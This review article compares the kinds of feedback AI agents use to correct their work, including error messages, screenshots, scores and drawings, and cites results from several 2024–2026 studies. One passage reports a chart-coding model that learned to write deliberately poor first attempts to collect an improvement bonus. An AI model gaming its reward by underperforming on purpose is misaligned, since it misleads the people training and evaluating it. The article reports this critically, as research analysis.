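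Training can improve a model on one requirement at the expense of another, as it did in the paper's second task. The model had to combine given numbers into an equation that equaled a target. Training cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's equations that missed the target from 25.4% to 2.7%, but the share that used the wrong numbers rose from 39.1% to 55.6%. For example, 73 + 3 equals a target of 76 but is wrong if 3 is not one of the given numbers. Correct answers still rose from 31.7% to 41.6%. One description of the validator in the paper includes the rule about numbers and another mentions only the target, so it is unclear whether training enforced both.

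Methods without an outside check have a similar weakness. SRPO's reward, which Liu and colleagues call "unhackable", measures only agreement with the model's own reflection. If the reflection is wrong about which step failed, training makes the wrong correction more likely. Light and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also reinforce mistaken explanations. Dixit and colleagues found the false lessons about a tomato by reading the agent's memory, but a false lesson in a model's weights is harder to read or delete. Developers should therefore test a retrained model on tasks with a stricter check than the one used in training before they use it.

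## Feedback in text, images and other signals

Most of the feedback described so far reaches the model as text. In 2024, Sun and colleagues claimed that text suits language models, while corrections to image lighting and corrections through non-verbal communication remain open problems. They did not test this claim or cite evidence for it.

The two examples, non-verbal communication and poor lighting, raise different problems. Non-verbal communication is non-text *feedback*, like a screenshot or a numerical score. Poor lighting is a fault in a non-text tool *input*, so the agent has to change a photograph instead of rewriting a string. The two problems can occur separately or together.

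| | Text feedback | Feedback in another form |
|---|---|---|
| **Text input** | An error message about a date | A screenshot of the web page that the agent's code produced |
| **Input in another form** | "This photo is too dark" | An arrow drawn on a picture to show where a chair should go |

An agent can often change a non-text input by writing a tool call. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 17 interactive visual tasks in which every action is a function call. A model restores a picture's colours with `rotate` and `saturate`, and moves a robot arm with `move` and three coordinates. A model could similarly brighten a dark photograph with `brighten(0.2)`. Judging from the new photograph whether 0.2 was enough is harder than writing the call, so much of the difficulty with non-text inputs comes from interpreting non-text feedback.

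### Why text might work better

The only reason Sun and colleagues give for text's advantage is its flexible length. That is a weak reason now, because current models also accept long series of images, although the models in VisGym did worse with the full history than with about the last four turns. Other possible reasons are inferences from how tool calls work:

- Text can quote the exact string to change, such as `2026-12-15`.
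- It is in the same medium as the call, so the model can copy a correction straight into its next attempt.
- Most tools already produce error messages.
- A sentence can explain a fault, while a score or a pass/fail verdict cannot.

In VisGym, the model receives a new picture and a short message, such as "executed" or "out of bounds", after each action. Wang and colleagues removed these messages from four tasks, including two mazes and a sliding-block puzzle. Average performance fell for all four models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

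Without the text messages, the models could still have detected a failed move from an unchanged picture. They could not have determined from the picture whether they had hit a wall or written the call in the wrong format, because both leave it unchanged. The test therefore removed some information along with the text. Even with the messages, some models kept moving into a wall after a message reported that they had hit it.

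In another test, the researchers redrew four puzzles with keyboard characters, so that models could solve them without processing an image. GPT-5's success rate rose on most of them, often to three or four times its previous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and showed no significant change on two. On a matchstick-equation puzzle, every model did much better with the image, probably because the keyboard characters distorted the digits.

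### Turning the scene into text

A common workaround is to describe a scene in words before the model acts on it. An early example is Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system from 2022 in which other software reported in text whether an action had succeeded and which objects were in view. The language model used these reports to choose the robot's next action.

*LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for web pages. The agent has to write code that reproduces a page from a screenshot. The system first turns the screenshot into a structured text description of each element's position, size, wording and colour, and of how the elements fit together. After running the agent's code, it describes the result in the same format, using measurements from the browser. Ordinary code then compares the two descriptions and lists the differences, such as a heading that is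 too small, along with the part of the agent's code that probably needs changing.

GPT-5.2 had one round of repair, starting from the same first drafts each time. Similarity to the target is scored out of 100.

| Feedback | Differences repaired | Similarity to target | New faults per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | – | 91.2 | – |
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 91.6 | 14.6 |
| Descriptions of target and result | 11.8% | 90.0 | 2.4 |
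| Descriptions and a list of differences | 46.3% | 91.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, with places in the code | 53.8% | 93.1 | 5.1 |

With only the two long text descriptions, GPT-5.2 repaired fewer differences than with a screenshot, apparently because it had to find the differences itself. With the list of differences, it repaired more than with a screenshot, and adding locations in the code helped further. These results support the idea that text works well because it can specify the exact string to change.

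The share of differences repaired favours the text method, because the system counts differences using its own descriptions. When a separate scorer measured similarity to the target, the full method beat the screenshot by only 1.5 points.

The translation into text also loses information. When Xiao and colleagues checked their descriptions of screenshots, the wording matched exactly in 93.3% of cases and the colour in 86.7%. But only 41.2% of sizes were within tolerance, and the system placed elements correctly in the page's hierarchy only 50.6% of the time.

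To test how much these errors mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write pages from the descriptions without the screenshots. It scored 92.3 with descriptions made from screenshots and 97.1 with descriptions derived from the original pages. The flawed descriptions still led to a slightly better score than the screenshots themselves, which gave 91.2, although making a description took an extra model call. Another model, DeepSeek-V4, scored 92.7 using only the text of the flawed descriptions.

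Web pages are relatively easy to describe in text because the browser can report the exact size and position of everything it draws, but a robot's camera doesn't provide these measurements. A description can also omit what needs correcting. For example, a list of the objects in a photograph won't help an agent notice that the photograph is too dark.

### Correcting code from the picture it produces

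Code for charts, diagrams and web pages can run without an error and still produce the wrong picture. In an example from *Learning Only with Images* (2025), a model wrote code to copy a pie chart, and written feedback described faults that were visible only in the picture. The first round of feedback pointed out that one slice should be separated from the rest, and the model fixed this and added a legend. The next round identified the wrong colours, which the model also corrected. The chart's similarity score rose from 75 to 83 and then 85.

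Some models struggle when they receive the picture itself. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write code to reproduce charts and then revise it once. Before revising, the model saw the chart its code had drawn, or the error message if the code had crashed. The table compares the two attempts. The last column includes only charts that rendered both times.

| Model | Programs that ran | Overall score | Change on charts that already rendered |
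|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% → 85.5% | 65.1 → 66.6 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2% → 95.5% | 80.9 → 81.3 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 96.7% | 81.8 → 82.9 | +0.85 |

The two Qwen models improved only because they repaired programs that had crashed, for which the feedback was text. Their revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, though GPT-4o improved its own. The comparison between text and image feedback is uneven, because almost any working chart is better than a crash, while a nearly correct chart is easy to make worse.

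Tang and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to revise its charts. Its revisions raised the scores of charts that already rendered by 0.30 points, a smaller gain than GPT-4o's. One version of the training gave a bonus whenever the second attempt beat the first. The model learned to collect the bonus by writing poor first attempts, only 64.5% of which ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. The final method omits the bonus and begins by training only the second attempt.

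Describing visual faults in words seems to help more. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet looked at web pages built from real requests and wrote a critique of each one. The model that had written the code turned the critique into specific changes and revised the page. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the average score rose by 6.2% after one round and 8.7% after three. Revising without a critique raised it by only 1.5%.

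The paper's headline gain of 17.8% is less convincing. For each page, the paper selects the version that the automatic judge scored highest, then reports that same judge's score. The critic was also a much stronger model than the one writing the code, so part of the gain may come from its better judgement rather than from seeing the page. A critic that read only the code would have been a useful control. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet did every job itself, its score still rose by 4.9% in the first round.

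In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) compared critics that saw code, images or both, using 100 edits to diagrams written in TikZ. Code in this drawing language can be very hard to interpret. Given the code for a drawing of a shark, GPT-4 described an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 described a seagull. A model asked to remove the shark's teeth might therefore delete its fins, and the code would still run.

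When Qwen3-VL-30B made the edits and Gemini 3 Flash checked them, the number of perfect edits rose by up to 16 or 17 if the checker was given the code, and by 11 if it was given only the images. When Gemini both made and checked the edits, giving the checker only the images helped most, but added just two perfect edits. Gemini's scores for its own edits had a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings when it was given the images, and 0.17 when it was given only the code. Perhaps a weaker editor needs feedback on which lines to change, while a stronger one makes mistakes that are easier to see in the images.

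### Correcting a click

A mark on an image works better than text for some corrections. Suppose the calendar assistant has no tool for creating events, so it has to click on 8 December in a screenshot. If it clicks on the wrong square, the harness can report the position as two numbers or draw a circle around it.

In *Chain-of-Ground*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given as coordinates with feedback given as a mark on the image, using screenshots of professional software. Qwen3-VL-32B chose a point, then saw its first choice and chose again. It found the right place 61.4% of the time in a single pass, 64.3% when it saw its first choice as coordinates, and 65.8% when that choice was marked on the screenshot. Li and colleagues did not test a second pass without the first choice, so the extra pass may account for some of the gain. The mark's small advantage over the coordinates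 makes sense, because the model doesn't have to work out where two numbers fall on the screen.

Other researchers train models to use visual feedback. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) describes a model that moves a visible cursor, sees where it lands and moves it again. *ZoomLynx* (2026) describes a model that uses a tool to enlarge part of an image. An untrained model may keep inspecting the wrong area when the enlarged part doesn't show what it needs, so the training data include the model's own failed calls and a teacher's repairs. *ManimCode* (2026) describes models trained to correct animation code from both error messages and criticism of the rendered result.

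Image feedback is less of an open problem than it was in 2024. Models can use it to correct charts, pages and clicks, though the measured gains are mostly small. Text feedback still works better for correcting code, provided it identifies the fault. The tests cover few of the newest models, which may be better at working from images.

### Text compared with a score

A score is even shorter than an error message and contains no advice. Reux and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on diagram edits: written criticism from Gemini, a fixed message that the edit had not been applied, and a score alone. The score measured how similar the new diagram was to versions that people had already judged perfect.

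Qwen made 33 to 36 perfect edits with written criticism from Gemini, and 28 to 30 with the fixed sentence or the score. Gemini got about 75 edits right at the first attempt and 85 with the score, its best result. The fixed sentence made Gemini's results worse because it told the model to change edits that were already correct.

The score helped Gemini mainly by stopping the loop once an edit was right. A real agent would not have perfect diagrams to compare with, so this result shows the value of an accurate stopping rule more than of scores in general. Written criticism is more useful when the model doesn't know what to change. In the 138 revisions the researchers read, perfect edits came only after criticism that located the fault, explained how to fix it, covered every fault and kept to the original instruction.

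### When people draw their corrections

People often prefer to show a correction instead of describing it. In *MCAD Multimodal Refinement of Computer-aided Designs*, McCarthy, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game called mrCAD. One player sees a target design made of lines, circles and arcs, and sends instructions to a partner who has to recreate it. In a controlled test with 100 designs, some pairs could use only text, some only drawings, and some both. The pairs had three rounds, one to create the design and two to refine it.

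Pairs using only text produced the least accurate designs, while drawings alone worked about as well as drawings and text together. However, the rules put text at a disadvantage, since the player had only 30 seconds and 200 characters for each message. The text-only pairs also had to describe the whole design in words in the first round, so the result doesn't measure refinement separately from that initial description.

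Text became more useful as the designs took shape. When players could both draw and write, they drew less and wrote more in later rounds. Players who could only draw often redrew the entire target because they could not easily show whether a line was a new shape or a change to an old one. A few words, such as "move the shape as shown", would have made that clear.

McCarthy and colleagues also had models take the partner's place and edit the design through tool calls, and measured how much of the remaining distance to the target each instruction removed.

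| | First instruction | Refinement instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | −11.9% |
| GPT-4o, drawings removed | 50.8% | −15.9% |
| GPT-4o, text removed | 54.0% | −12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.8% | −5.1% |

On average, the models' refinements moved the designs further from the target. The measure penalizes small errors more heavily in later rounds, when they can be large relative to the remaining distance. Still, GPT-4o failed at refinement with text, with drawings and with both, so an inability to read drawings doesn't fully explain its failure. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

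Designers who refine AI-generated pictures also benefit from drawing. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) had 30 designers and design students use typed prompts, pen marks or both. Pen marks were clearer and faster for changes to position or size, and reduced workload. Typed prompts remained effective for materials and overall style. The combination received the highest ratings overall.

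The typed prompts had some visual help, because the designers first selected an area of the picture with a mouse. The study also compared a pen with a mouse and keyboard, so it didn't isolate the difference between drawing and writing. Still, it makes sense that an arrow is better for showing where to move a chair and a sentence is better for asking for red velvet. Neither study tested gestures, so they don't fully answer Sun and colleagues' question about non-verbal communication.

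### When less accurate feedback helped

More accurate feedback does not always lead to better actions. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that can block each other. The model has to work out how they do from the results of its moves. After each move, it received a camera image, an image with depth information, or an exact text description of every part's position.

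The model solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials with each kind of feedback. It reached that success rate within 11 moves with ordinary images and within 15 with the exact text, even though it misread the result of a move more often with images (about 22% of the time, versus 5% with text). With only ten trials for each, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

The researchers suspected that the misreadings were helping, so they ran a simulation with a different model, GPT-4o. All the feedback was text, but with a set probability it stated the opposite of what the last move had done. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles with accurate feedback and about two-thirds when 40% of the reports were false. Above 40%, its success rate fell.

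GPT-4o repeated a sequence of at least three moves in about 80% of trials when feedback was accurate. These loops were about a quarter less common when 40% of the reports were false, and trials with fewer loops tended to succeed more often. When a part fails to move, an accurate report gives the model the same description as before, so it may try the same moves again, while a false report gives it a different description and may lead it to try something else. This resembles the copying of failed calls that Gumaan measured, though Zenkri and Brock show only that loops and failures occur together.

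False reports would be a poor remedy in real use because an agent might wrongly believe that it had sent a payment or deleted a file. A harness could instead try to break the loop with accurate information, such as which moves the model has already tried from the same position and what happened.
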